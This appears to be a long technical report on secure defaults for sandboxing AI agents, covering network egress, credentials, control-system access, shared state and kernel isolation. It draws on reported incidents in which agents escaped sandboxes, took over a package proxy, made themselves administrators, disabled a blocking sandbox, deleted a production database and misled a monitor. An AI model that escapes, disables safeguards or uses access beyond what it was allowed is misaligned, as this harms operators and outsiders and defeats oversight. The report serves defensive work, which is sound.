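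The change also gave less protection on machines running agents than on those running web applications, because an agent with a shell can request a session token. The uptake figures therefore show how slowly a default spreads, but not how many machines are safe to run agents on.

### GitHub tokens, Google accounts and storage

GitHub also began with an optional setting in April 2021, when it let administrators choose a read-only job token but kept read/write as the default (GitHub, 2021). It noted that read-only access is enough for a job that only copies and builds code, which describes most test runs.

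GitHub changed the default on February 2, 2023, for new customers only, so the change couldn't break existing customers' workflows. But an old workflow copied into a new repository may fail because it needs write access. Its author can fix this by listing the permissions it needs. The repository's owner can also switch the default back to read/write, which is quicker but gives more access to every job without stated permissions.

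It is unclear how widely the read-only token has been adopted. Moazen and colleagues report a figure of 46.3% and cite an earlier study that found 99.8% of workflows overprivileged. The difference can't be used to measure the effect of GitHub's change, because the earlier study counted workflows with read/write access, while theirs counted individual jobs in popular repositories. In 2025, Abrokwah and Ghaleb still described write access as GitHub's default, so knowledge of a new default can also spread slowly.

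Google Cloud has a similar problem with the service account it attaches to virtual machines by default. In September 2024, Datadog found that this account could edit almost anything in the project on 13% of machines and read all the project's stored files on another 20%. The combined share was 33%, down from 37% a year earlier.

Google restricted these default accounts in 2024, so Datadog's survey came too soon to measure the full effect. Datadog recommends an organisation policy that stops Google from granting the permissions automatically. It also advises customers to give each machine a different account, which would protect the machines they already run.

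Use of a safer setting can grow without much reduction in exposure, as happened with Amazon's storage buckets. Since April 2023, AWS has blocked public access to new buckets by default, which can prevent future accidents but didn't close existing public buckets. The share of buckets with this protection rose from 73% in 2023 to 79% in 2024, while the share that were public fell only from 1.5% to 1.48%.

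Microsoft made the same change for new Azure storage accounts in November 2023. The share of Azure containers that were public fell from 5% to 2.6% in a year. This looks more successful, though the share would also fall if customers created many private containers and left the public ones open.

### Why Kubernetes can move faster, and where it waits

A Kubernetes cluster gets new defaults when its administrators upgrade to a new version. Even after pods began to receive expiring tokens, Kubernetes created a permanent token for each new service account and stored it as a Secret. A permanent token worked from anywhere, so a copy in an old CI log could stay useful for years. *Kubernetes service account tokens*, a technical guide, explains that Kubernetes stopped creating one for each new account in version 1.24.

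Since Kubernetes version 1.26, administrators haven't been able to restore the old default, so every newer cluster creates service accounts without permanent tokens. By contrast, only about half of AWS machines required version 2 of the metadata service six years after its release. Managed services can adopt such changes on their own schedules. For example, Huawei Cloud's *Service Account Token Security Improvement* says the Kubernetes change applies to its clusters from version 1.25.

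The change didn't delete tokens that Kubernetes had already created, and people can still create permanent ones by hand. Doing so was probably the easiest fix for scripts that expected to find a token in a Secret, so an agent that can read Secrets may still find a permanent token, even in a new cluster.

Kubernetes sometimes waits before turning on a restriction. Kubernetes' *Feature Gates* says beta features are usually on by default, but the limit on token audiences (the services for which a node can request tokens) was off by default when it reached beta in version 1.32. Kubernetes turned it on in version 1.33.

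The documentation doesn't explain the delay, but compatibility is a likely reason. Storage drivers can request tokens meant for particular outside services. If the new check wrongly rejected one of these requests, a pod might not be able to use its storage.

Adding a narrower permission is easier than tightening a broad one because existing software keeps working. Kubernetes introduced a narrower alternative to `nodes/proxy` as an option in version 1.32, turned it on by default in 1.33 and made it permanent in 1.36, according to Kubernetes' *Fine-Grained Kubelet API Authorization Graduates to GA* (2026).

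A feature can also be "on by default" without changing anything. Kubernetes 1.35 gave storage drivers a safer way to receive service-account tokens, in a field reserved for secrets. The feature is on in every cluster, but Kubernetes' *A Better Way to Pass Service Account Tokens to CSI Drivers* (2026) explains that each driver has to opt in, so a driver that nobody updates still receives tokens the old way.

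### What makes a tighter default work?

Applying a tighter default to existing resources probably makes the biggest difference, because old settings can persist. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of AWS user accounts with access keys more than three years old rose from 20% to 30%, according to Datadog. For Google service accounts, it rose from about 17% to 29%. Vendors exempt existing resources to avoid breaking them, so customers who want the safer setting everywhere have to change those resources themselves.

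AWS lets customers opt out of the new default by turning version 1 of the metadata service back on without restarting the machine, so a team can try the safer setting and quickly undo it if something fails. But a team can also turn version 1 on to fix one old program and then forget to turn it off again. Datadog's figures don't separate machines whose owners opted out from machines that the new default never reached, so they don't measure how often this happens.

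A saved template can override a new default without anyone opting out again. On AWS, a value in a launch template takes precedence over both the account's default and the image's setting. If the test-repair agent's machine starts from an old template that explicitly allows version 1, it will accept version 1 even after an administrator has made version 2 the account's default. An administrator can block such launches with an organisation-wide policy, but the team then has to correct the template before starting another machine.

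Changing the images and templates that people start from can therefore do more than changing an account setting. SUSE, which makes a widely used version of Linux, worked with AWS to require version 2 in its new images, according to SUSE's *Image Changes in AWS EC2 for IMDS Access*. The Fedora Project prepared a similar change for its version of Linux. Developers who pick one of these images get the safer setting even if they don't know the metadata service exists, unless the account's settings or the launch request override it.

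## Which defaults matter most when the workload is a model?

For most agents, open egress matters most, closely followed by credentials the agent can pick up from its surroundings. Power to change the control system comes third, state shared between runs fourth, and kernel isolation fifth. Published evidence supports ranking the first two at the top, but their order depends on where the agent runs and whose losses count. The ranking of the other three is a judgement.

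### Criteria for comparing defaults

Six questions help to compare one kind of access with another.

1. Does it work without a software flaw? The test-repair agent can use a stray key at once, but it can escape a patched, well-configured container only by finding a new flaw.
2. How far does it reach beyond the task? Write access to the project folder mostly affects the agent's own team, while an open network lets it affect strangers.
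3. Can anyone undo the harm? PocketOS recovered its deleted data, but it couldn't have recalled that data if the agent had published it.
4. Does the access outlast the run, or link it to other runs? A file in a shared cache can affect a job that starts days later.
5. Would anyone notice its use? WorkOS, which makes software infrastructure for developers, took five days to notice that someone was using an internal sales tool without permission, according to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026). It noticed only when the intruder began retrieving records in bulk. A researcher later said that the intruder was a security-testing agent that had left its sandbox.
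6. What does closing it cost? A restriction that breaks ordinary work won't last long, because the team will loosen it.

The first three deserve the most weight, because they determine how easily access leads to harm and how bad the harm is.

### How agents differ from ordinary software and human intruders

| | Ordinary software | Human intruder | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running new code | Rarely part of its job | Has to break in first | Part of its job |
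| What steers it | Its source code | The intruder's own aims | A model, which may follow text it reads |
| Copies | Many, all doing much the same | A few people | Possibly thousands, each trying something different |
| When something blocks it | Reports an error | Tries other ways while they seem worth the time | Often keeps trying until its budget runs out |

Defenders of ordinary software spend much of their effort patching flaws and checking input to keep intruders from running code. This does little to restrain an agent, because its operator has already let it run code. The remaining limits are where that code can connect and which permissions the agent holds, so the defaults for network egress and credentials matter more. CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition for AI security, recommends treating an agent as an insider threat because of its access and skill, whatever its intentions. A hostile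 web page or bug report can also redirect an agent that started with a harmless task.

Defenders can sometimes notice a human intruder's attack and respond in time, but this is much harder with agents. Docker's *17,600 Actions* (2026) calculates that a person who spent 30 seconds on each recovered action from the Hugging Face intrusion would need 147 hours. The whole campaign lasted about 108 hours. Docker sells sandboxes for agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the arithmetic is sound. Controls that refuse access automatically therefore matter more than alerts that a person must act on.

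Agents working in parallel can also take risks that a lone intruder would avoid. Redwood Research found that some agents in OpenAI's July test ran experiments that could ruin their own tasks because the results would help the other agents. Shared state is therefore more dangerous with agents like these than with separate copies of a web server.

Closing a single route is less useful when the agent is persistent. Anzenna's *the agent was cheating on a test* recounts how Hugging Face's list of approved addresses rejected the agent's requests, and the agent then found two other ways through the same code. Models vary in persistence. When Marchand and colleagues asked models to escape from containers, GPT-5.2 stopped early in 92% of its failed attempts, while Claude Opus 4.5 always continued until it ran out of budget.

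### The ranking

The control system here is whatever sets the agent's limits, including a cluster's API server, a cloud account's management tools and the agent's own sandbox settings.

| Group | Needs a software flaw? | Reach | Can anyone undo the harm? | Outlasts or links runs? | Visibility | Cost of closing | Basis for its place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Egress | No | Any system on the internet | Not if data leaks | Yes, through files left elsewhere | Fairly good | Moderate | Evidence, but its lead over credentials is a judgement |
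| 2. Credentials from the surroundings | No | Whatever they allow | Some deletions | Yes, until they expire or someone revokes them | Poor | Moderate | Evidence |
| 3. Power to change the control system | No | A whole cluster or cloud account | Often only by rebuilding | Yes, through new accounts and workloads | Good if audit logs are on | Low for most agents | Judgement |
| 4. State shared between runs | No | Other runs | Usually, once someone finds it | Yes | Poor | Low to moderate | Judgement, mostly from one incident |
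| 5. Kernel isolation | Usually | The host and everything on it | Often only by rebuilding | Possibly | Mixed | Moderate | Judgement, and likely to change |

Egress comes first mainly because it was involved in so many of the recorded cases. In six of nine cases from 2025 and 2026, an agent in testing or training used an outgoing connection in a way its operators hadn't intended. These were Irregular's tests, AISI's tests, the Kimi K3 test, ROME's training, the Hugging Face intrusion and the WorkOS breach. Tighter egress rules would probably have prevented most of them. In the other three, the PocketOS deletion, the Kiro outage and the Cline attack, a credential or role mattered more.

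This count probably favours egress, since most of the published cases come from tests and training rather than ordinary work. Outgoing traffic is also only moderately visible. It was the first warning sign at AISI and Alibaba, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face sent their results out through the company's own API and datasets, according to the timeline quoted by Schneier on Security. That traffic can look like normal use of a permitted site to a network filter.

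Credentials are a close second. An agent that has them doesn't need to exploit a flaw, and its use of them looks like routine administration. Most stolen tokens eventually expire. According to trackr.live, a stolen signing key does not, and the service that normally issues tokens has no record of those forged with the key. Restricting egress or credentials can also disrupt legitimate work. Docker warns that narrow egress rules break package installation and that short-lived credentials can expire in the middle of a long task.

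Power over the control system has the widest reach because an agent that has it can undo the other restrictions. After agents became administrators of an OpenAI cluster in July, they created public load balancers, which may have exposed some internal systems to the internet (OpenAI). In a case described by CoSAI, Claude Code got around a list of forbidden programs and, when a sandbox blocked that route, turned the sandbox off.

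It ranks third because agents seldom start with this power. An ordinary Kubernetes service account can change almost nothing by default, so an agent usually needs a stronger credential first, and removing that credential closes both routes. But if an agent can edit its own sandbox settings, this is the first thing to fix, because every limit in those settings depends on it.

NVIDIA's red team, which tests agents by attacking them, has published two priority rankings that partly differ from this one. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* makes egress limits and write-protected configuration files mandatory, but only recommends hiding secrets and isolating the kernel. *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* gives top priority to controlling who may use the agent, followed by a hardened sandbox that the agent can't reconfigure, then egress,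 then secrets.

Both NVIDIA posts rank egress and protected configuration above credentials. That makes sense for the threats they address. The first post is mainly about hostile text that steers an agent, and the second is mainly about agents that almost anyone on a company's network could talk to. But in the PocketOS and Kiro cases, nobody was steering the agent towards harm, and neither agent needed to change its configuration.

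Shared state ranks fourth because it mostly increases what agents can do with other kinds of access. Redwood Research counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the agents' message board and concluded that the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent probably couldn't have reached alone.

Agents can benefit from shared state without running at the same time. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in the package proxy's cache. They used it to make themselves administrators of the proxy again. A company that runs thousands of agents could reasonably rank shared state second among these defaults, though it is a much smaller risk for a company that runs one coding agent at a time in a fresh environment.

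### The case for putting kernel isolation first

Models can now find previously unknown flaws, and CoSAI notes that Claude Mythos Preview has found them in major operating systems. An agent with this skill might escape from a container that its operator had patched and configured correctly.

A kernel flaw can also let an agent defeat other controls on the same machine. With root access to a Kubernetes node, the agent can get the token of every pod on that node and, in many clusters, remove the network rules, because the network plugin enforces them there.

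Marchand and colleagues provide the best measurements of escape skill. Their benchmark has 18 tasks, each with a known weakness that the researchers added on purpose. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, succeeded in about half its attempts. Mythos Preview, announced less than five months later, solved every task at least once.

The improvement is real but smaller than these figures suggest, because the first is a success rate per attempt, while the second counts a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. Mythos Preview also had a token budget 40 times as large. In the first round, no model solved the hardest tasks. The researchers still conclude that plain Docker isolation is insufficient and cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises treating a virtual machine as the bare minimum.

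However, an agent that can find new flaws threatens every kind of software barrier. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through flaws in a package proxy. In October 2026, the security startup AIR reported a flaw in the network filter of Vercel Sandbox, a widely used tool for running code in isolation. The flaw could let an agent send data to unapproved destinations (Smalley, 2026, *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*). These flaws are a good argument for several independent barriers, but they don't show that the kernel should be the first one.

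The barriers also protect against different things. A virtual machine wouldn't have saved PocketOS's database, because the agent used a valid token over a permitted connection. Egress control can still work after an agent has taken over its machine, as OpenAI's network controls did until the agent went through the package proxy.

Kernel isolation should rank higher where several customers share a host, or where the egress rules run on the same machine as the agent. Attacks on it may also be the easiest to detect. All 14 of Mythos Preview's failed attempts in the benchmark ended with the sandbox unresponsive, which an operator would probably notice. NVIDIA says the overhead of a virtual machine, which gives the agent its own kernel, is often modest compared with the time the agent spends waiting for its model.

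### The case for putting credentials first

After the initial break-in, the agents at Hugging Face relied mostly on valid permissions. The agents in the PocketOS deletion and the Kiro outage, which happened during ordinary operations rather than tests, also relied mostly on valid permissions.

Egress rules can also fail to protect a secret that the agent can read. In NVIDIA's tests, blocking outgoing connections slowed the attackers, but they still got agents to reveal credentials through the chat window. CoSAI reports a test of nine models in a sandbox whose only outside connection was to the model's API, where some agents used that API's web-search features to reach other sites. If the agent never receives the secret, it can't leak through either route.

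An agent can cause harm without leaving its environment. CoSAI describes a case from Australia in which a consumer's agent cancelled a stranger's reservation while booking a gym class. The agent was allowed to use the gym's booking system, which didn't check whose reservation the agent was cancelling. A network filter would have let the request through, because the agent needed that connection to do its job.

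But removing an operator's own credentials does little to protect outsiders. Delinea notes that Claude models broke into other organisations during Anthropic's tests using techniques as basic as exploiting weak passwords. Those passwords belonged to the victims, and OpenAI's agents found Hugging Face users' tokens on the public internet. The operators couldn't have removed these passwords or tokens, but they could have blocked network access.

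Which default matters most depends partly on whose losses count. Egress comes first for harm to outsiders, and credentials probably come first for harm to the operator's own systems. Credentials should also come first for an agent that needs the open web or works inside a production cloud account. The test-repair agent does neither, so its operator could provide a private copy of its libraries and block most network access with little downside.

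### What evidence would decide between these orders?

The most useful experiment would give the same agents the same ordinary tasks several times, tightening a different group of defaults each time, and compare how often they overstepped and how much harm they could have done. If agents with a closed network and stray credentials did as much damage as agents with an open network and no credentials, credential defaults would matter most.

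Existing benchmarks mostly address narrower questions. The 2026 survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* lists six papers on escape and adversarial testing. They include Marchand and colleagues' benchmark; RedCode, which tests whether agents will run or write risky code; and SandboxEval, which checks a testing framework for leaks and unwanted network access. These tests can show that a barrier is weak, but not whether strengthening it would prevent more harm than strengthening another.

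The case for kernel isolation would be much stronger if agents began escaping from patched, correctly configured containers without anyone asking them to. A benchmark built on previously unknown flaws could give earlier warning, but it would be hard to keep the flaws secret and replace them as vendors fixed them.

Companies could also publish what their controls blocked. OpenAI, for example, now runs high-risk research code in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network control. It could report how many attempts each layer stopped and how many got past the first layer but not the second. These counts would show which barriers agents test most often and which ones fail.

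## What should a secure default baseline for agents contain?

A secure baseline gives an agent a disposable copy of the files it works on, a kernel separate from the host's, and nothing else until someone asks for it. Podala Narasimha starts from the rule that "the model is not a security boundary", so each control must still work after hostile text has taken full control of the agent.

The table begins with network access and credentials, since those defaults matter most for most agents.

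| Control | What it withholds | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing traffic blocked at two independent layers | Every address that nobody approved | Two lists to maintain |
| Credentials from a broker, for one task at a time | Keys the agent could copy or keep | Another service to run and protect |
| No service-account token | The cluster's API server | Almost none, unless the agent manages the cluster |
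| No metadata access | The machine's cloud role | Some add-ons and image builds stop working |
| No shared writable state | Ways to affect other runs | Slower downloads and builds |
| A disposable environment for each task | Whatever an earlier run left behind | Start-up time, or idle pods |
| A separate kernel | Direct access to the host's kernel | Slower system calls, or more memory |
| Logs kept outside the environment | The chance to act without a record | Storage, and someone to read them |

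### Blocking outgoing traffic twice

Two layers of blocking help only if a single failure can't disable both. The inner layer can be the pod's network policy or a filter on the machine that runs the agent. The outer layer should be a firewall or gateway outside that machine, so that an agent that gets root access to the machine can't tamper with it. OpenAI uses both layers for its high-risk research code and is adding controls meant to keep a workload from changing its own network rules. With two layers, each new destination requires two changes, and a developer whose download fails may have to check both.

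Hawk is a system that runs agent tests on Kubernetes using Inspect, AISI's testing software. By default, a test's pod can reach only the cluster's name service and the other pods in the same test. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes internet access as "something you opt into, not something you opt out of". These rules don't apply when Inspect runs on other systems such as Docker, which uses its own network settings.

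Name lookups should be restricted like other traffic. A lookup can reach a stranger's server, so an agent could send data out in the names it looks up. Podala Narasimha's sample network policy doesn't prevent this, because it permits lookups of any name. Docker Sandboxes, Docker's product for running coding agents, sends lookups to an internal resolver that enforces the network policy, according to Docker's *Default security posture*.

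The connection to the model is harder to close, because most agents can't work without it. Podala Narasimha lists it as a remaining risk, since anything the agent reads can leave through it. METR has a trusted program outside the sandbox call the model and pass only commands and files to the sandbox, so the sandbox needs neither a route to the model nor a key for it. The trusted program has open internet access, so an agent that exploited a flaw to take it over would defeat this protection. The connection is still safer there than in the environment where the agent runs code it has just written.

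#### When the allowed proxy is the weak point

The July intrusion began at a package proxy that OpenAI had allowed on purpose. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) concludes that an allowlist gives an agent "the reach of any destination it can take over", so even a list with one entry can amount to open access.

GitLab recommends treating any internal service that an untrusted workload can reach as if it faced the internet. For a package proxy, the operator should limit the connections it can make and block routes that package downloads never use, such as those for administration and token refresh. Blocking the token-refresh route would probably have stopped the agents from taking over OpenAI's proxy in June, because they exploited a flaw in that route. A package proxy's traffic also varies little, so bulk uploads or repeated requests for missing packages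 are easy to notice.

For ordinary approved sites, METR's proxy accepts only requests that fetch data, with an exception that lets Git copy a repository but not upload to it. METR acknowledges that a fetch request can still send data out in its URL.

Removing the proxy is safer still. If a project has a fixed list of libraries, the team can put them in the container image and block all package traffic. Someone then has to rebuild the image whenever the list changes, which is little work for a test run but a lot for an agent whose job is to try out new libraries.

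Filtering by hostname also has limits. Podala Narasimha reports that Microsoft warns of possible slowdowns above about 1,000 requests per second per pod, and that Google's version handles at most 50 addresses per hostname. A test run should stay well below Microsoft's threshold, but a site that spreads its traffic over many servers might exceed Google's limit.

### Credentials and the broker

Turning off the automatic service-account token isn't quite enough, because a pod's author can still attach one by hand. According to Kubernetes' *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)*, Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project for running agents, has an optional admission policy that rejects both automatic and manually attached tokens. Podala Narasimha adds a rule on the node that kills any sandbox process that opens the path where tokens are normally mounted, which covers tokens attached by mistake.

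The same admission policy forbids pods from sharing the host's network. This doesn't reliably block the metadata service, because containers on an ordinary pod network can often reach it too. The Kubernetes project overstates the protection when it says the policy effectively blocks the service. A network rule is more dependable. METR blocks the metadata service, and the separate address from which EKS pods get cloud credentials, in every Kubernetes sandbox, regardless of how a test is configured.

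Some tasks do need a credential. A credential broker is a program outside the sandbox that holds the real credential and uses it on the agent's behalf. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes one for Git:

1. The Git program inside the sandbox logs in to a proxy with a credential made for that purpose.
2. The proxy checks the credential and the contents of the request, for example that the agent is pushing to the branch chosen for the task.
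3. The proxy attaches the real token and sends the request to GitHub.

If a hostile web page causes the agent to print its credential, an attacker who reads it can't use it on GitHub. Docker Sandboxes also keeps real credentials outside the sandbox, and a program on the host adds them to the agent's requests.

A broker can also limit what an agent can do with a token that its provider made too broad. PocketOS's token let the agent delete a database as well as manage web domains. The token would have been much safer behind a broker that permitted only domain changes, provided the broker could tell the two kinds of request apart, which often requires reading their contents.

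An agent's credential should be issued when its task starts and expire when the task ends. In Podala Narasimha's design, a gateway exchanges the user's token for a narrower one that names both the user and the agent, and a tool allows only what both are permitted to do, so the agent can't delete the test database just because the developer can. A broker can also renew a short-lived credential during a long task so that it doesn't fail halfway.

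Even if a broker hides a key from an agent, the agent can still misuse the key within the broker's rules. METR warns that a web page that repeats a request's headers would reveal the key, so a rule should name the exact paths where the broker may use the key. A broker is also an attractive target, as Hugging Face's connector was, so it should hold a separate, narrow credential for each system.

### Disposable environments and shared files

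Deleting an agent's environment after each task also removes any altered tools, stray files or messages to later agents. Docker Sandboxes keeps whatever the agent installs, even through restarts, until the user removes the sandbox, so a team that wants a new sandbox for each task has to delete the old ones itself. Kuo (2026), one of Agent Sandbox's developers, announced in *Agent Sandbox updates* that an administrator can set a time after which the cluster cleans up finished environments.

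Starting a fresh environment for each task takes time. Kubernetes (2026) reduces the wait with a warm pool, a group of sandboxes that are already running. Google Cloud's *Agent Sandbox* says its managed version can provide a sandbox in less than a second. The customer pays for the memory that idle sandboxes use, so a pool suits a company that starts agents all day better than one that starts a few each week.

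Deleting an agent's sandbox doesn't undo the agent's changes to files shared with the host. By default, Docker Sandboxes lets the agent write to the developer's project folder, including build scripts and Git hooks, which are scripts that Git later runs automatically on the host. Docker also offers a mode in which the agent can only read the original repository and works on a private copy. The developer then has to bring the changes back, but can review them at that point.

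A sandbox with write access to a shared folder can change what other sandboxes read from it, even if their own access is read-only. Docker's sandboxes, for example, can share a store of skills, which are instructions and tools that agents load. Access is read-only by default, but Docker notes that a single sandbox with write access can change what all the others load. A build cache has the same weakness, so if agents' jobs read from it, only a job without an agent should write to it.

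### A separate kernel

Three technologies keep an agent from using the host's kernel directly.

| Technology | How it works | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| gVisor | A program that acts as a kernel answers the container's system calls, so far fewer reach the host's | Slows work that makes many system calls |
| Micro virtual machine | A small virtual machine, with its own kernel, runs the agent's code | Memory for each kernel; the host must be able to run virtual machines |
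| Kata Containers | Kubernetes starts each pod inside such a machine, and teams manage it like any other pod | The same, plus suitable nodes |

The Linux flaw Copy Fail exposed the host from inside a container. In a virtual machine, an exploit for it would most likely have affected only the virtual machine's kernel, which the operator deletes after the task. A flaw in gVisor or in the software that runs the virtual machine would still let an agent escape, so operators have to patch those too.

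gVisor slows down test suites that open thousands of small files, so a team should time its own tests with and without it.

Kubernetes has no cluster-wide default for the container runtime, which makes the choice easy to get wrong. METR warns that if a test's author doesn't name a runtime for a container, the container usually runs on the host's kernel, unless the operator has configured Hawk to set a different runtime. Agent Sandbox's admission policy avoids this by rejecting any sandbox that doesn't name gVisor as its runtime.

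A strong outer boundary can make an agent more useful, because it allows more freedom inside. Docker lets the agent act as root within its virtual machine, install packages and run its own Docker service without affecting the host's packages or Docker service. Agent Sandbox's stricter policy forbids root and every Linux capability, even under gVisor. That suits an agent whose tools the team can install in advance, but an agent that has to set up unfamiliar software would probably get stuck.

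### Logs the agent can't change

An agent that controls its environment can alter any log kept there, so the useful records come from the proxy, the API server and the cloud account. METR's proxy records the method, address and result of each request it forwards, along with the rule that allowed it. It also records refused requests, up to a limit.

When a test is set up with access to the whole internet, however, some types of Hawk sandbox get no proxy and therefore no request log. These runs most need a log, so an operator who grants such wide access should record requests another way.

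OpenAI is introducing the same minimum monitoring of identities, networks and control systems in all its research environments. It is also adding tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate task would involve touching. Any use of a decoy credential deserves attention, so planting one is a good way to notice an agent searching for keys.

### What existing baselines deny

The table shows what each baseline denies before anyone asks for more.

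| Baseline | Public internet | Internal network and metadata | Files and credentials | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Sandbox, from a template with no network policy | Allowed | Denied | An optional policy denies tokens and host folders | An optional policy requires gVisor |
| Google's managed Agent Sandbox | Unclear | Denied | Tokens and host folders denied | gVisor |
| Podala Narasimha's design, for code sandboxes | Denied | Denied | No token or secrets | gVisor or Kata |
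| METR's Hawk, standard level | Denied, but a test's author can open it | Metadata and other tests' pods always denied | No model key | Often the host's |
| METR's Hawk, strict level | Denied, but whoever starts the run can name sites | The same | No model key; the proxy can add other credentials | gVisor or a virtual machine |
| Codex on a laptop | Denied | Denied | Access typically limited to the project | The host's |
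| Claude Code with its sandbox on | Asks at each new domain | Asks at each new domain | Writing limited to project and temporary folders | The host's |
| Docker Sandboxes | Denied | Denied | No credentials; project folder writable | Its own |
| OpenAI's high-risk research code | Denied, except through a cached service | Approved destinations only | Not described | Its own |

Agent Sandbox protects a team only if the team uses the right parts of it. The simplest example in Kubernetes' *Overview* doesn't specify a runtime, so it uses the cluster's default, and Kubernetes' *Composing Sandbox with Network Policies* treats network rules as something to add. Since version 0.2.1, a sandbox made from a template that doesn't define a network policy automatically gets one that blocks internal addresses and the metadata service (Kubernetes' *Announcing Agent Sandbox v0.2.1!*).

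This default appears to leave the public internet open, since *feat* (vicentefb, 2026), the code change behind it, allowed public addresses. An earlier draft also blocked name lookups, and a reviewer objected that agents would stop working and users would paste in rules that allow everything. Another reviewer was more worried about giving every agent open access by default, since a user who pastes in such a rule has at least chosen to "open the door". vicentefb settled on public name servers, which let agents look up public sites but not internal services.

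This compromise protects the operator's own systems well but does very little to protect outsiders. An agent in such a sandbox could still attack a stranger's website or publish the company's source code. Teams should therefore write their own policy in the template. Google's customers should check theirs too, because Google Cloud calls its network default "Default Deny" but mentions only internal networks and the cluster's control system. Google's version is otherwise easier to rely on, since it requires the strict settings rather than offering them, and Google Cloud's *Enable Agent Sandbox on GKE* lists no charge beyond the machines themselves.

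Of the two coding agents, Codex has the more restrictive defaults. OpenAI ships it with network access off and a sandbox that the operating system enforces. Claude Code has a similar sandbox, but according to Anthropic's documentation, users have to turn it on, and it restricts shell commands rather than everything in a session. Both products share the laptop's kernel, and limits on writing don't stop an agent from reading credentials stored on the laptop. Codex users can mark particular files as unreadable, but to protect all their secrets they need to know where each one is stored.

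METR's strict level and Docker Sandboxes come closest to the full baseline among the systems a team can study or use now. OpenAI's plan goes further on networks, but parts of it are still in progress and OpenAI hasn't published results. Podala Narasimha's design is the broadest, but no measurements support it. Nobody has yet published the cost of running all eight controls together.

### The test-repair agent, before and after

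Suppose the test-repair agent runs in a pod on the company's cluster, with a job token for the repository and a few keys a colleague put in the environment.

| | Ordinary defaults | Baseline | Needed for the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | The repository, perhaps with write access | A private copy | Reading and editing a copy |
| User | Root, with the runtime's usual Linux capabilities | An ordinary user with none | An ordinary user |
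| Kernel | The host's, often with no system-call filter | gVisor | Running a compiler and the test |
| Cluster | A service-account token | No token | Nothing |
| Cloud | Often the machine's role | No role | Nothing |
| Network | Other pods and the whole internet | Downloads from one package mirror | One library |
| Secrets | Whatever the environment contains | None | None |
| Other runs | A writable shared cache | A read-only cache | Reading the cache |
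| Memory and time | No limit on memory, hours of running time | A margin above a normal test run | The same |

Under the baseline, the agent gets a fresh sandbox containing the code and the compiler. It runs the test, reads the error, downloads the missing library from the mirror and edits its copy of the code until the test passes. It saves its change as a file. A separate job without an agent opens a pull request from that file, much as GitHub Agentic Workflows does, and the cluster deletes the sandbox.

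The team should rerun the test outside the sandbox, on a clean copy with the change applied, in case the agent altered its test tools. Hawk can keep a scorer or hidden tests in a container with no network, so the agent can't contact it.

If the test needs a database, the team can fill one with invented records and run it in its own container, on a network shared only with the agent's container. The agent can then delete every table without harming anyone. This takes some setup, but a good test shouldn't depend on production data anyway.

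Under this baseline, the agent loses the ability to look up an error message online or restart another team's server. If the test fails because of that server, the software that runs the agent has to let it finish by reporting the problem. Otherwise the agent may look for other access, as in Anthropic's January case.

### Exceptions

Some tasks will need more access than the baseline allows, and people will turn the sandbox off if that is the only way to get it. Codex has a full-access setting that removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts, but OpenAI suggests that a rule for one kind of command is "often a better fit than broadly expanding access". OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes company-wide settings that limit its own staff to the two sandboxed modes, so they can't choose full access.

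The best time to request an exception is before the task starts, when nobody is waiting for an answer. The request should name the exact access, the task, the reason and an end time. For the test-repair agent, it might be for downloads from one extra registry, for this repository, until six o'clock, because the library moved there. The owner of the system that the exception opens should decide. A developer who wants a test to pass can judge what access the agent needs better than whether that access is safe for the payroll database. On a personal laptop, the user is usually both the developer and the owner, so OpenAI's choice to send Codex's approval prompts to the user by default is reasonable.

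In Hawk's strict mode, whoever starts a group of tests lists its allowed sites in the group's configuration. A single test can be stricter than its group but never looser. The list therefore also records what each run could reach, and it applies only to that run.

Agents will still need to do things that nobody foresaw. NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs agents in sandboxes, blocks a connection to an unlisted site, logs it, and shows an operator the address and the program that tried to connect (NVIDIA). Podala Narasimha suggests holding a risky action until a person has seen who requested it, why, and what it would change, and has approved it. The approval covers only that exact action and expires, so the agent can't reuse it for another.

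People who see dozens of approval requests a day start approving them by habit. The most effective remedy is to ask less often, which a tight sandbox makes possible. Anthropic offers a mode in which Claude Code runs sandboxed commands without asking. Podala Narasimha sorts actions by risk, so that the agent may read and propose changes freely but needs approval to change production directly, and no one can approve a production deletion through that process.

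A second model can also review requests, as Codex's optional auto-review does. OpenAI's early tests suggest it would have flagged most, but not all, of the dangerous actions in the July intrusion. An agent's explanations can mislead the reviewer, as happened with one of Anthropic's monitors. Model review therefore best suits small requests, such as a download from an unfamiliar documentation site.

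Some limits should have no exceptions. No Docker policy setting can allow access to the host's Docker service or direct connections between sandboxes, and METR's block on the metadata service has no exceptions either. The agent's own sandbox settings should also be off limits to it.

Exceptions should expire automatically, so that someone has to ask again to keep one. Otherwise each becomes another inherited setting that nobody remembers choosing. Requests for exceptions can also show where the baseline is too strict. If ten teams ask for the same registry in a month, it probably belongs on the standard list.

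### Testing that the baseline still holds

Settings that used to work can fail after an upgrade, a new add-on or a template change. Agent Sandbox includes automated tests for its admission policy. The tests start a real API server, submit one acceptable sandbox and 17 that each break a rule, and check that the server rejects all 17. They finish in a few seconds, so a team can run them after every change.

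These tests check what the API server accepts, but they can't show what a running agent can reach. While working on Agent Sandbox's network default, vicentefb found that pods in the warm pool carried a different label from the one the network policy looked for, so the policy didn't apply to them even though it looked correct. A network plugin that ignores policies causes the same problem.

The remedy is to test from inside, in a sandbox that came through the same pool and template as the agent's.

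| Test from inside the sandbox | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Connect to an unlisted public site, another team's pod and the API server | All fail |
| Ask the metadata service for credentials | Fails |
| Look for a service-account token and for keys in the environment | None |
| Write to a shared cache | Fails |
| Look for a file that the previous run left | Missing |
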